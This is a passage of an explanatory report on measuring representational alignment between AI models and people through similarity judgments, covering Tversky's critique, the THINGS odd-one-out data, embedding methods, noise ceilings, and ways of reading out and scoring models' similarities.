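# Comparing the concepts of AI models and people through similarity judgments

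## What does it mean to compare a model's concepts with a person's?

Similarity judgments are people's answers to questions about how alike things are. A psychologist might ask how similar a cat is to a dog on a scale from 1 to 20, or which of a cat, a dog and a car is the odd one out. Psychologists have collected such answers since the 1950s to infer how people organize what they know. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to AI models and compared the two sets of answers. They want to find out whether a model that labels cats and cars correctly also relates them to other things roughly as a person does.

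In this field, a concept is the knowledge that lets a person or model recognize, compare and reason about a kind of thing, such as a dog or a hammer. Someone with the concept "cat" can pick out a cat in poor light, tell that a cat is more like a dog than a car, and guess that a cat they have never met has a heart. Nobody can inspect a concept directly, so researchers study representations, which are the internal states that stand for items in a mind or a network. When a person looks at a photograph of a cat, a pattern of brain activity stands for the cat, and when a neural network processes the same photograph, a pattern of numbers does.

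Those numbers come from the network's units, which are arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit computes one number, and the list of numbers from one layer is that layer's activations. If a layer has a thousand units, the cat photograph produces a thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The dog and the car are two other points in that space. An embedding gives each item a position in such a space, arranged so that nearby items count as similar. A layer's activations can serve directly as an embedding. A researcher can also build an embedding from human judgments alone.

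This report discusses several kinds of model. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to output a category, such as "tabby cat". A self-supervised image model learns from pictures without labels or captions. An image-text model learns from pairs of pictures and captions to give each picture an embedding close to that of its caption. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and people question it in words. A multimodal language model also accepts pictures as part of the question.

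### Why researchers compare similarities and not units

We can't compare a network's representation of a cat with a person's by matching individual units to neurons, because we don't know which unit corresponds to which neuron. Brain scanners also record voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, rather than single neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, identified this missing correspondence as a complication in testing network models against brain activity. The problem is worse with behaviour, since a person's ratings include no units to match with the network's.

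We can avoid this problem by comparing relations among items. In an invented example, a toy network with two units produces the values 1 and 4 for a photograph of a cat, 2 and 4 for a dog, and 6 and 0 for a car. We can then list the straight-line distances between these points in a table beside one person's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how different the same things are.

| Pair | Person's rating of difference | Distance in the network |
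|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | 1.0 |
| dog and car | 8 | 5.7 |
| cat and car | 9 | 6.4 |

The two columns use different scales, but they put the pairs in the same order, and an ordinary correlation can measure that agreement. If the network's two units were swapped, so that the cat's numbers read 4 and 1, a unit-by-unit comparison with the original network would show a mismatch for every item, but the distances would stay the same. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call comparing distances a trick, and it is useful because it lets a researcher compare a person with a network, or a monkey with a person, without first deciding which parts correspond. Three pairs are weak evidence, since two unrelated systems would put them in the same order one time in six. A set of 100 items yields 4,950 pairs, and unrelated systems are much less likely to agree across that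 many.

The table also contains information that correct labels leave out. A network could separate animals from vehicles perfectly whether it kept every animal distinct or placed all animals at a single point. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that the arrangement matters for what a system can do next, because the system can easily group items that are close together and ignore their differences. The arrangement therefore provides a basis for generalization.

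Even one person does not have a single fixed similarity table. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a comparison between brain activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that handles object recognition, and people's explicit judgments of the same images. Both tables separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgments also separated humans from other animals and man-made from natural things, divisions that the brain activity did not emphasize. The human side of a comparison with an AI model therefore depends on how similarity is measured in people.

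### Shepard's psychological space

Treating similarity as distance is an old idea in psychology, and its most influential advocate was the American psychologist Roger Shepard. He helped develop multidimensional scaling, a procedure that uses people's similarity judgments to try to place items in a space with few dimensions, so that the pairs people find most alike are closest together. The researcher then tries to interpret the dimensions from the finished map, since they aren't specified in advance. A map of animals and vehicles, for example, might have living things on one side and machines on the other, with size running from top to bottom.

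Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, tied this psychological space to learning. He defined the distances so that the chance that a learned response will carry over from one stimulus to another depends on the distance between them in the same way for any set of stimuli. His law of generalization describes how that chance falls with distance. On this view, a psychological space can be used to predict what a person will do next, as well as to summarize the answers they have already given.

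Researchers still use this approach. Some have used it to chart how children's representation of numbers changes as they grow up, and *Food, mammals, & countries* (Izydorczyk and Bröder, 2026) provides similarity data and recovered dimensions for those three domains so that others can build models of judgment, categorization and memory on them. The approach also suits neural networks unusually well, because a layer's activations are already points in a space. Most comparisons between people and models start by measuring how far apart two points are.

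### Tversky's objection

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that treating similarity as a distance assumes too much, because human judgments put in doubt all three rules that a mathematical distance obeys. The first rule is that nothing is nearer to an item than the item itself, and every item is equally near to itself. The second is that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. The third is that the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b.

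Tversky challenged the first rule with recognition experiments in which people identify an object as some other object more often than as itself. He challenged the third with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all. Tversky admitted that such cases do not strictly refute the rule, which concerns exact sums of distances. His main target was the second rule, symmetry, and he had experimental evidence against it.

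Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students made the less prominent country the subject of the sentence. To test whether this was only a habit of speech, he gave two other groups of 77 students the same pairs in opposite orders and asked them to rate on a 20-point scale how similar the first country was to the second. The average rating was reliably higher when the less prominent country came first. The same pattern appeared in a task with no rating scale, in which people saw two block letters in quick succession. They mistook the two for the same letter in 17.1% of cases when the variable letter was contained in the standard one (as F is in E), and in 12.4% when the standard letter was contained in the variable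 one.

To explain this, Tversky dropped points and distances and described each item by a set of features. His contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the sets of features of items a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β set how much each part counts. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

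Asymmetry follows if people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing they compare it with, so that α is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features North Korea and China share have a salience of 10, North Korea's own features have a salience of 2, and China's own features have a salience of 8 because people know much more about China. Let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

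- North Korea to China: 10 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.8
- China to North Korea: 10 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.2

In general, the gap between the two directions is (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]. It is zero when the two items are equally salient or when α = β. We would expect α = β when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are these two to each other?"

Researchers can get the features by asking people to list them. Tversky had 40 students list the characteristics of 12 vehicles, such as a bus and a sled, and had another 48 rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. Predictions based on the number of shared and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many students had listed it raised the correlation to 0.87. That is strong for a prediction made without using the ratings, though vehicles are a well-defined category and the study included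 only 12.

Calling this asymmetry a "refutation" of the idea that similarity works like distance, as some do, overstates the problem. Tversky wrote that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, and the asymmetry in the letter experiment was under five percentage points. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) observe in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* that the odd-one-out task treats comparisons between images as symmetric. A study that compares people with AI models using only that task therefore cannot find an asymmetry in either, even a large one.

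### Context, and Goodman's question

Tversky's second objection was that the similarity between two items depends on which other items are present. He asked one group of 35 students which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden while 36% chose Hungary. In a second group, which saw Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. His explanation is that people give more weight to features that help them group the items they see. With Poland present, the division between the Eastern bloc and the other countries stands out, and Austria is on the same side as Sweden.

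Norway may simply have taken votes from Sweden. The two Nordic countries together drew 40% in the second group, not far below Sweden's 49% in the first. But Tversky reports that the effect also appeared when students ranked the options instead of choosing one, and vote-splitting should not change whether someone ranks Sweden above Hungary. The Austrian case is also extreme, as the average shift across all 20 sets of countries was 9 percentage points.

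The wording of the question also affects similarity judgments. Tversky asked one group of students which pair was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the two Germanies. He asked another group which pair was more *different*, and 70% also chose the two Germanies. The students knew a great deal about both German states, so they could find many shared features when judging similarity and many distinctive ones when judging difference. Asking for the most similar item may therefore not be interchangeable with asking for the least similar, even for the same items.

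A few years earlier, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had taken a harsher view in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar means almost nothing until one specifies in what respect, because any two things share some property. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander notices the bags' shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. The three could give different answers about which two bags are most alike without any of them being wrong.

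Psychologists have mostly taken this problem as a reason to be more precise, and have kept studying similarity. One solution is to keep Shepard's space but let the context stretch some of its dimensions and shrink others. As Born and colleagues recount, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgments very well once the dimensions are reweighted in this way.

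Image models usually lack this adjustment. A typical network turns each picture into activations separately, so the activations for a picture are the same whatever other pictures surround it. Born and colleagues give an example with pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart, and a canoe. Their model without context grouped the cart with the canoe, as vehicles, and made the dog the odd one out. People who had a picture of a deer as the reference grouped the cart with the dog, presumably because of the horse, and left out the canoe. When the researchers added a component that reweights the model's embedding according to the reference picture, the model made the same choice as the people. The first version's choice doesn't show that it had the wrong concept of a cart, because it had no way to take the deer into account. A low score on such a test therefore mixes that limitation with any real differences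 in what the model has learned.

### Representational alignment

Representational alignment is the general name for what these comparisons measure. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. For people and models, this means in practice how much the two agree on which items are alike. The definition also covers two people, or a person and a monkey. The paper lists three things researchers do with representational alignment: measure it between two systems, bring two systems' representations into one shared space, or change one system to increase its alignment with the other.

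Representational alignment is easily confused with value alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals people want it to. A system can have either one without the other. It could sort every animal and vehicle exactly as people do and still act against their wishes. A chess program that reliably stops on command has no representation of a dog to compare with a person's.

People measure representational alignment for several reasons. Cognitive scientists want models of the mind. If a network's table of similarities matches people's, the network becomes a candidate explanation of how people judge similarity, and any differences show what the explanation is missing. Engineers hope that a network whose similarity judgments are closer to people's will handle unusual inputs better or learn new categories from fewer examples. A more immediate reason, mentioned by Born and colleagues,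 is that developers increasingly use models in place of human raters because human ratings are expensive, and a model that judges similarity differently from people will give different ratings.

The remaining reason is that some people propose building AI systems that reason as people do, so that people can anticipate the systems' conclusions. These proposals rest on the assumption that the systems' concepts are close enough to ours. Similarity judgments are a fairly easy way to check this, but only a first check, because two systems can agree that a cat is more like a dog than like a car and still draw different conclusions about cats when they learn something new about dogs.

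## How are people's similarity judgments and property lists collected?

Researchers ask people either to compare items with one another or to describe them one at a time. The comparison methods differ greatly in how many questions they require. This table shows how many it takes to ask about every combination once, for 45 objects and for 1,854, the size of the largest set discussed below.

| Method | 45 objects | 1,854 objects |
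|---|---|---|
| Rating pairs | 990 | 1.7 million |
| Odd-one-out triplets | 14,190 | 1.06 billion |
| Anchored triplets | 42,570 | 3.18 billion |

### Rating pairs and arranging items on a screen

In a rating study, a participant sees two items and gives a number for how similar they are. Jiang, Sanders and Cowell (2022), in *Visual and semantic similarity norms for a photographic image stimulus set*, collected such ratings for 120 photographs of objects and animals and 120 of scenes, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. The ratings covered both visual similarity and similarity in meaning, which partly answers Goodman's question about the respect in which things are similar. People rated pairs only within each of four categories (inanimate objects, animals, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes). This reduces the number of pairs but leaves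 no measure of how similar a dog is to a kitchen.

The main weakness of ratings is that people use numbers differently. Suppose Anna rates cat and dog 18 out of 20, and cat and car 11. Ben rates the same pairs 10 and 2. Both rate the cat as more similar to the dog than to the car. But if a study splits the pairs among many people, it might collect only Ben's 10 for cat and dog and Anna's 11 for cat and car, which would make the cat appear more similar to the car. Researchers can rescale each person's answers, but only if each person has rated enough pairs to show how they use the scale.

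Arranging items is faster. The participant drags pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem, so one arrangement of 16 pictures gives 120 distances. Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014), in *MM-MDS*, used this method for 240 object categories with 16 or 17 photographs each. For larger sets, people can arrange different subsets of the pictures in turn, a method called multi-arrangement. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, use two sets of judgments collected this way, one covering 118 photographs and the other 144, each from only 20 people.

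On a flat screen, no more than three pictures can be equally far from one another, so someone who finds four things equally different has to put at least one in the wrong place. This method also can't detect the asymmetries Tversky found.

### Odd-one-out and anchored triplets

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the closest pair. Two people who use a rating scale differently would still both pick the car from a cat, a dog and a car, so the task avoids that problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people don't need to know how similar two things seem to them, only which pair is closest.

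The disadvantage is that each answer contains little information. The researcher gets a single click whether the choice is easy, as with the car, or there is no obvious odd one out, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra. The difference between these cases shows only after many people have answered. For *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, researchers wanted judgments on all 14,190 triplets of 45 objects, so they divided them into 43 groups of 330 and gave each participant one group. They told participants to set aside 30 minutes to an hour.

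Triplets don't settle Goodman's question, though, since one person may choose by colour and another by use. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* addressed this by collecting perceptual, conceptual and contextual judgments separately for 190 objects.

In an anchored triplet task, participants decide which of two items is more like a third, the anchor. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a study that used this task with 30 words and collected 3,600 judgments, 200 from each participant. Guessing is right half the time in this task and a third of the time in the odd-one-out task, so raw scores from the two are not comparable.

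Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) suspect in *VICE* that an anchor narrows the comparison, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. A person might notice the anchor's most prominent feature, such as the pink of a flamingo, and choose the option that has more of it. Without an anchor, people have to compare three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to decide all three comparisons. This possibility is a reason not to treat the two kinds of triplet as interchangeable.

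### Listing, checking and rating properties

Similarity judgments show that people find two things alike but not why, so psychologists also ask about their properties. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had people list the attributes of members of categories such as fruit and furniture. The members people considered most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category.

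Later researchers collected much longer lists and published them as concept-property norms. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main ones. In 2005, Ken McRae and colleagues had hundreds of people name properties of 541 objects and obtained 2,526 distinct properties. For a hammer, these might include "is a tool", "is heavy" and "is used to hammer nails". In 2014, Barry Devereux and colleagues extended this to 638 objects and 5,929 properties.

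Free listing is open-ended, but people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Someone may write that an animal is found in Florida but not that it is an animal. People also rarely think of properties that matter only in unusual situations, such as that a tomato can be thrown. A property is either on the list or not, so the norms don't record how heavy a hammer is. The number of people who mention a property does roughly indicate its importance. Researchers have since had language models write such lists too, and a later section covers how these compare with people's lists.

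Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking people yes/no questions about whether each listed property is true of each concept, which picks up properties nobody thought to mention for that concept. Checking all 2,526 of McRae's properties against all 541 objects takes about 1.37 million questions, even if each is answered only once. The answers can also overstate what is in people's minds, since someone who agrees that a tomato can be thrown may never use that fact when thinking about tomatoes.

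Researchers can also fix the properties in advance and have people rate every word on each one. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues did this in 2016 with 65 scales, including sensory, motor, spatial, emotional and social aspects of meaning. They chose the scales based on evidence that the brain represents each of these kinds of information. *THINGSplus* contains ratings of objects on properties such as heaviness, graspability and pleasantness. Fixed scales show how strongly each property applies, but experts have to decide beforehand which properties matter, and Anna and Ben's problem with numbers applies here too.

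Zheng and colleagues point out that neither listing nor rating properties shows which ones people rely on when they use a concept. They instead collected only choices and inferred the dimensions from them.

### The THINGS data

People made these odd-one-out choices about photographs from THINGS, a database covering 1,854 kinds of object. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used 1.46 million choices. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 participants.

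Participants on Mechanical Turk saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but gave no rule for what makes something odd. The median choice took 2.8 seconds. Workers were paid $0.10 for 20 trials and could do as many batches as they liked. In total, 14,025 workers made 5.5 million choices, which comes to about $27,600 at that rate. The researchers then discarded 14.8% of the choices by excluding workers who repeatedly answered too fast, gave overly repetitive answers, or reported more than three different ages.

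The 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, though every pair of objects appeared together at least once and about eight times on average. The approach works only if a fairly small number of dimensions explains most choices, so that answers about some triplets predict answers about others. Each object was shown as a single photograph, so a judgment about "dog" in these data is a judgment about one picture of a dog.

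### From choices to an embedding

Zheng and colleagues turned the choices into an embedding with a method called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each object a list of numbers, x, one for each dimension. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product x_i·x_j, which we get by multiplying their values on each dimension and adding up the results. In a triplet of i, j and k, the probability that people judge i and j to be the closest pair is

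P(i and j closest) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

Here is an invented example with three dimensions.

| | Animal | Found at home | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| dog | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The product for cat and dog is 1.0 × 1.4 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 2.0. For cat and car it is 0.5, and for dog and car 0.3. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 10.39. Cat and dog are the closest pair with probability 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71, which makes the car the odd one out. The dog is the odd one out with probability 0.16 and the cat with probability 0.13.

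This rule can reproduce some effects of context. A tomato and a milk carton go together when the third item is a table, because both are food. If the third item is wine, the milk may pair with the wine instead, because both are drinks. The rule can yield both choices with a fixed product for each pair. But because those products don't change with the third item, the rule can't represent Tversky's stronger claim that context changes the weight of the features themselves.

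To find the numbers, the researchers start with 90 dimensions and random values, then adjust the values to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−(log probability of all the observed choices) + λ × (sum of all the values)

The first part rewards predicting what people chose. The second part penalizes large values, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty pushes most values towards zero, so each object has only a few substantial dimensions, which is what "sparse" means. The method also forbids negative values, so each value can be interpreted as how much of some quality an object has. Without these constraints the dimensions would mean little, because rotating all the objects together in the space leaves the products unchanged.

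Zheng and colleagues kept 49 dimensions after dropping the nearly empty ones. People can name most of them, for example as "food-related" or "red". *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) highlights the finding that 6 to 11 dimensions per object are enough for 95–99% of the model's performance. To test the embedding, Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every triplet of 48 objects and refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of those objects. The similarities predicted by the refitted model correlated at 0.90 with those measured from the choices.

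The number of dimensions depends on the starting point and the amount of data, so 49 is not a count of the dimensions in the human mind. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same procedure 11 more times from different starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average only about 39 had a close match in another run. With all 4.70 million choices, Hebart and colleagues got 66 dimensions, close to what they had predicted before collecting the extra data. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting an old one, for example into plant-related and green. Accuracy on new triplets didn't improve (64.6% with the smaller data and 64.1% with the larger), but predictions of similarity within a category, such as among animals, improved for seven of the eight datasets they checked.

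VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) uses the same choice rule as SPoSE but estimates each value as an average with a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that values are either close to zero, because the dimension doesn't apply to the object, or spread over a wide range. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values reliably above zero, which replaces SPoSE's arbitrary cut-off. On the 1.46 million choices, the two methods were about equally accurate, with 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. With only 5% of the choices, SPoSE was barely better than guessing, while VICE did much better. VICE's dimensions also varied less from run to run.

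The VICE paper gives a formula for the number of choices needed to guarantee that an embedding predicts new triplets about as well as the ones it was fitted to. With the recommended settings, this comes to about 7.5 million choices for 1,854 objects and 50 dimensions. This is very cautious, since both methods predict well with a fifth as many.

Ordinal embedding is the older and more general family of methods. It looks for positions in a space such that the order of the distances matches people's choices. In one version, the crowd-kernel model, the probability that someone finds item j more like the anchor i than item k is

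P = (μ + d_ik²) / (2μ + d_ij² + d_ik²)

where d is the distance between two items and μ is a constant. With μ = 1, a dog at a squared distance of 1 from the cat and a car at 9, people choose the dog with probability 10/12, or 0.83. The 30-word study used this model to place its words in three dimensions. These methods work well for maps with few dimensions, but they have no sparsity or positivity constraints, so the dimensions usually don't have clear meanings.

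*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) converts the THINGS triplets into a table of pairwise similarities and then breaks the table down into dimensions. This method predicts 63.97% of new choices, and SPoSE predicts 64.12%. Such similar results from different methods suggest that the embedding reflects people's choices more than the fitting procedure.

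### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% should be compared with the best score a model could get, which is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. If 71% of people pick the car as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a car, a model does best by always answering "car", and it will still disagree with 29% of them. The best possible score for a triplet is the share of people who gave the most common answer, and the noise ceiling is the average of that share over many triplets. If answers split 20/30/50 on one triplet and 10/80/10 on another, the noise ceiling is the average of 50% and 80%, which is 65%.

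To estimate the ceiling on how accurately a model can predict people's choices in THINGS, Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and got 67.22% (±1.04). Zheng and colleagues got 67.3% from 614 triplets with at least 20 answers each. Their model scored 63.7% on the same triplets, about 89% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

This figure is probably a little too high, because with only 25 answers, chance alone makes one option look more popular than it is. If people picked at random, the most popular of the three options would get about 43% of the answers on average, not 33%. The estimate also varies with the sample. The 2023 paper reports ceilings of 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67% for three sets of repeated triplets, so a difference of one point between a model and the ceiling is not meaningful.

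Some studies report how often two people agree, which is a lower number. In the 30-word study, the embedding predicted 75% of new judgments, the same as the average agreement between participants. If 85% of people choose the same option on every anchored triplet, two random people agree only about 75% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 85%. A model that matches the agreement between people can therefore still improve.

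Hebart and colleagues also measured how consistent individuals are by showing the same people the same triplets twice. This gave a within-person ceiling of 86.34%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses this higher ceiling when it tests models on THINGS triplets. A score of 64% is about 95% of the between-person ceiling but 74% of the within-person ceiling, so readers need to know which ceiling a study used.

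### Whose judgments are these?

The gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS comes from stable differences between people. If 60% of participants pick the car, everyone might pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always pick it. The within-person consistency suggests the second is closer to the truth. But the repeats came only 16 to 20 trials after the originals, so some people may have remembered their answers. Hebart and colleagues therefore treat 86% as an upper limit.

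SPoSE and VICE ignore differences between people because they fit one embedding to everyone's answers together. This embedding is an average that may not match any single person. A model that agrees with it agrees with the majority, but could still be less similar to a given person than another person is.

The sample isn't representative of humanity. Muttenthaler and colleagues note in the VICE paper that the workers were in the United States and that the embedding may reflect biases common in that population. Workers who reported their gender included about three women for every two men, and the average reported age was 37. The objects are limited to things that people can photograph and name with an American English noun, which leaves out concepts such as justice or debt.

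Researchers have started to use triplets for other kinds of items. The VICE paper also covers 2,372 adjectives and 36 foods, and *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from more than 1.8 million judgments of photographs of materials. AligNet's *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (2024) documents a newer set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, for testing models trained on human similarity data.

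We know less about how groups of people differ. McKnight (2022) used the 49 dimensions to compare adults aged 25–35 with adults aged 50–60. McKnight also compared how much six-year-olds and adults group things by category, like a dog and a cat, or by their role in the same situation, like a dog and a leash. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect expertise to matter too, since a chef may sort foods differently from other people, but they did not test this.

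We can't use the THINGS choices to study cultural differences, because all the workers were in one country. But in 2004 the psychologists Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett reported that Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans to group words by their relationship, such as monkey and banana, and less likely to group them by category, such as monkey and panda. If this holds for photographs of objects, a model could lose points on THINGS for an answer that many people elsewhere would give.

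## How is a model questioned, and how is its agreement with people scored?

People answer a similarity question with a click, but a network that sorts photographs into categories gives no such answer, so researchers have to derive one. The method they use to obtain a model's similarities is called the readout. They can use the model's activations unchanged, transform them with weights fitted to human judgments, or ask the model the question in words.

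### Cosine similarity between activations

The researcher feeds each picture to the network separately, records the activations at one layer, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

Here x·y is the dot product and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The toy network from the first section produced (1, 4) for the cat, (2, 4) for the dog and (6, 0) for the car. The cosine is 0.98 for cat and dog, 0.45 for dog and car, and 0.24 for cat and car. Cat and dog have the highest cosine, so the researcher records the car as the model's odd one out.

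Muttenthaler and colleagues used this readout to compare image models with the THINGS judgments. They preferred the cosine to the plain dot product because it nearly always gave similar or better agreement with people. Late layers agreed with people more than early ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they tested both the final scores for each category and the layer just before them, and reported whichever agreed better with people.

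Language models require more choices because they split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute activations for each one. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models one word at a time. They recorded activations at three places within every block of layers, using the word's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole word. Instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, received the word formatted as a chat message.

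They also subtracted the average activations over all words, because the cosine depends on where the zero point lies. For example, adding 100 to both units of the toy network would raise all three cosines above 0.999 without changing the distances between the items. Subtracting the average removes such a shared offset, and in most cases it slightly improved agreement with people.

Linhardt and colleagues report each model's score at its best layer. This slightly inflates the scores, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. The effect is probably small, because with 2,539 triplets chance moves a score of 80% by only about 0.8 points. Choosing the layer on some triplets and scoring it on others would avoid the problem.

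This readout needs no human data, adds nothing to the model, and works for models that can't answer questions. However, nobody knows which layer, if any, holds a model's knowledge of concepts. The readout also gives each unit the weight it happens to have in the network, which may not be the weight that matters for similarity.

### A linear probe

A linear probe changes those weights. The researcher multiplies each item's activations x by a matrix W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the units. For example, a network might have one unit for redness and one for being an animal, and produce (3, 0) for a fire engine, (3, 1) for a ladybird and (0, 1) for a black beetle. The dot products are 9 for fire engine and ladybird, 1 for ladybird and beetle, and 0 for fire engine and beetle, so the beetle is the odd one out. If W divides the first unit by three and triples the second, the products become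 1, 9 and 0, and the fire engine is the odd one out. The network already distinguished animals from vehicles, but redness had more effect on the original dot products.

In practice, the researcher finds W by fitting it to human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues define the similarity of items i and j as (Wx_i)·(Wx_j) and put it into the same choice rule that SPoSE uses. They then look for the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

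−(average log probability of the observed choices) + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W)

As in SPoSE, the second term keeps the values small. This matters because W has a million entries for a layer of a thousand units, enough to memorize many choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects into two groups, fitted W on triplets from one, and scored it on triplets from the other. They also applied the fitted W to the two sets of arrangement data, which came from different people and different pictures.

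Besides the layer, the experimenter chooses the human data for fitting, the strength of the penalty, and how flexible the transformation may be. The argument for the probe resembles Nosofsky's point about reweighting. A network can contain the distinctions people use but weight them differently, and a comparison of raw activations would miss this. A good score after probing shows that a linear map can use the information, but not that the network relies on it. Part of the agreement also comes from the human choices used for fitting.

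### Prompted answers

A model that handles language can do the similarity task directly. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models questions of the form "Which item is most similar to cat: dog or car?" and told them to reply with only the item's name. They collected 35,000 answers from each model about 128 of the THINGS concepts, using a separate prompt for each answer. They had estimated that they needed about 26,900 answers (128 items × 30 dimensions × log₂ 128). From the answers they built a 30-dimensional embedding for each model with the crowd-kernel method described above, and compared it with the human embedding.

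The experimenter chooses the wording, the order of the options and what to do with unusable replies. Linhardt and colleagues adapted the instructions people had received, adding warnings against answering in a full sentence or repeating the anchor. They randomized the order of the two options and averaged over three runs. Almost every reply from OpenELM, a family of small models, still broke the format, and those models scored zero. Their activations agreed with people about as well as those of the other models, so the zero reflects a failure to follow instructions.

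A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the experimenter also decides how to sample from these probabilities. Suppose the model gives 70% to "dog", which is also what most people say. If the experimenter always takes the most likely reply, the model agrees with the majority every time, but if replies are drawn at random according to their probabilities, it agrees 70% of the time. Studdiford and colleagues kept each model's default sampling settings, which can differ between models.

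Their main argument for prompting is that it is fair, because people and models take the same kind of test and nobody has to decide which layer to read. Prompting also works for models whose activations outsiders can't see, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In this study, however, people had picked the odd one out of three photographs, while the models read words and chose between two options. Studdiford and colleagues report that the two forms of the question give comparable structures, which partly answers the concern about these differences.

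### Four scores

Odd-one-out accuracy is the simplest score:

accuracy = (triplets on which the model picks the item people picked) / (all triplets)

For anchored triplets, the score is the share of triplets on which the model and people choose the same one of the two options. Accuracy depends only on which pair is closest, so the margin and the order of the other two pairs don't matter. Linhardt and colleagues checked separately whether the models' choices were clearer on triplets where people agreed more, and found only a weak relationship (correlations below 0.4).

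Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise dissimilarities, like the ones in the first section. The researcher ranks the pairs in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and no pairs are tied. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues recommend ranks in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) because there is rarely a good reason to expect the two sets of distances to be proportional. But ρ doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between distances, so a model in which cats and dogs are almost identical can get the same score as one in which they are only slightly closer than cats and cars.

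Spearman's ρ can rate a crude model, such as one in which all animals are equally alike, above the true model. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A for models that predict ties like these. It is the number of times the tables put two pairs of items in the same order, minus the number of times they put them in opposite orders, divided by the total number of comparisons.

Procrustes R² compares two embeddings with the same number of dimensions. The researcher shifts, rotates and rescales the model's embedding until its points lie as close as possible to the human ones, and then computes

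R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances still separating matching points) / (sum of squared distances of the human points from their average)

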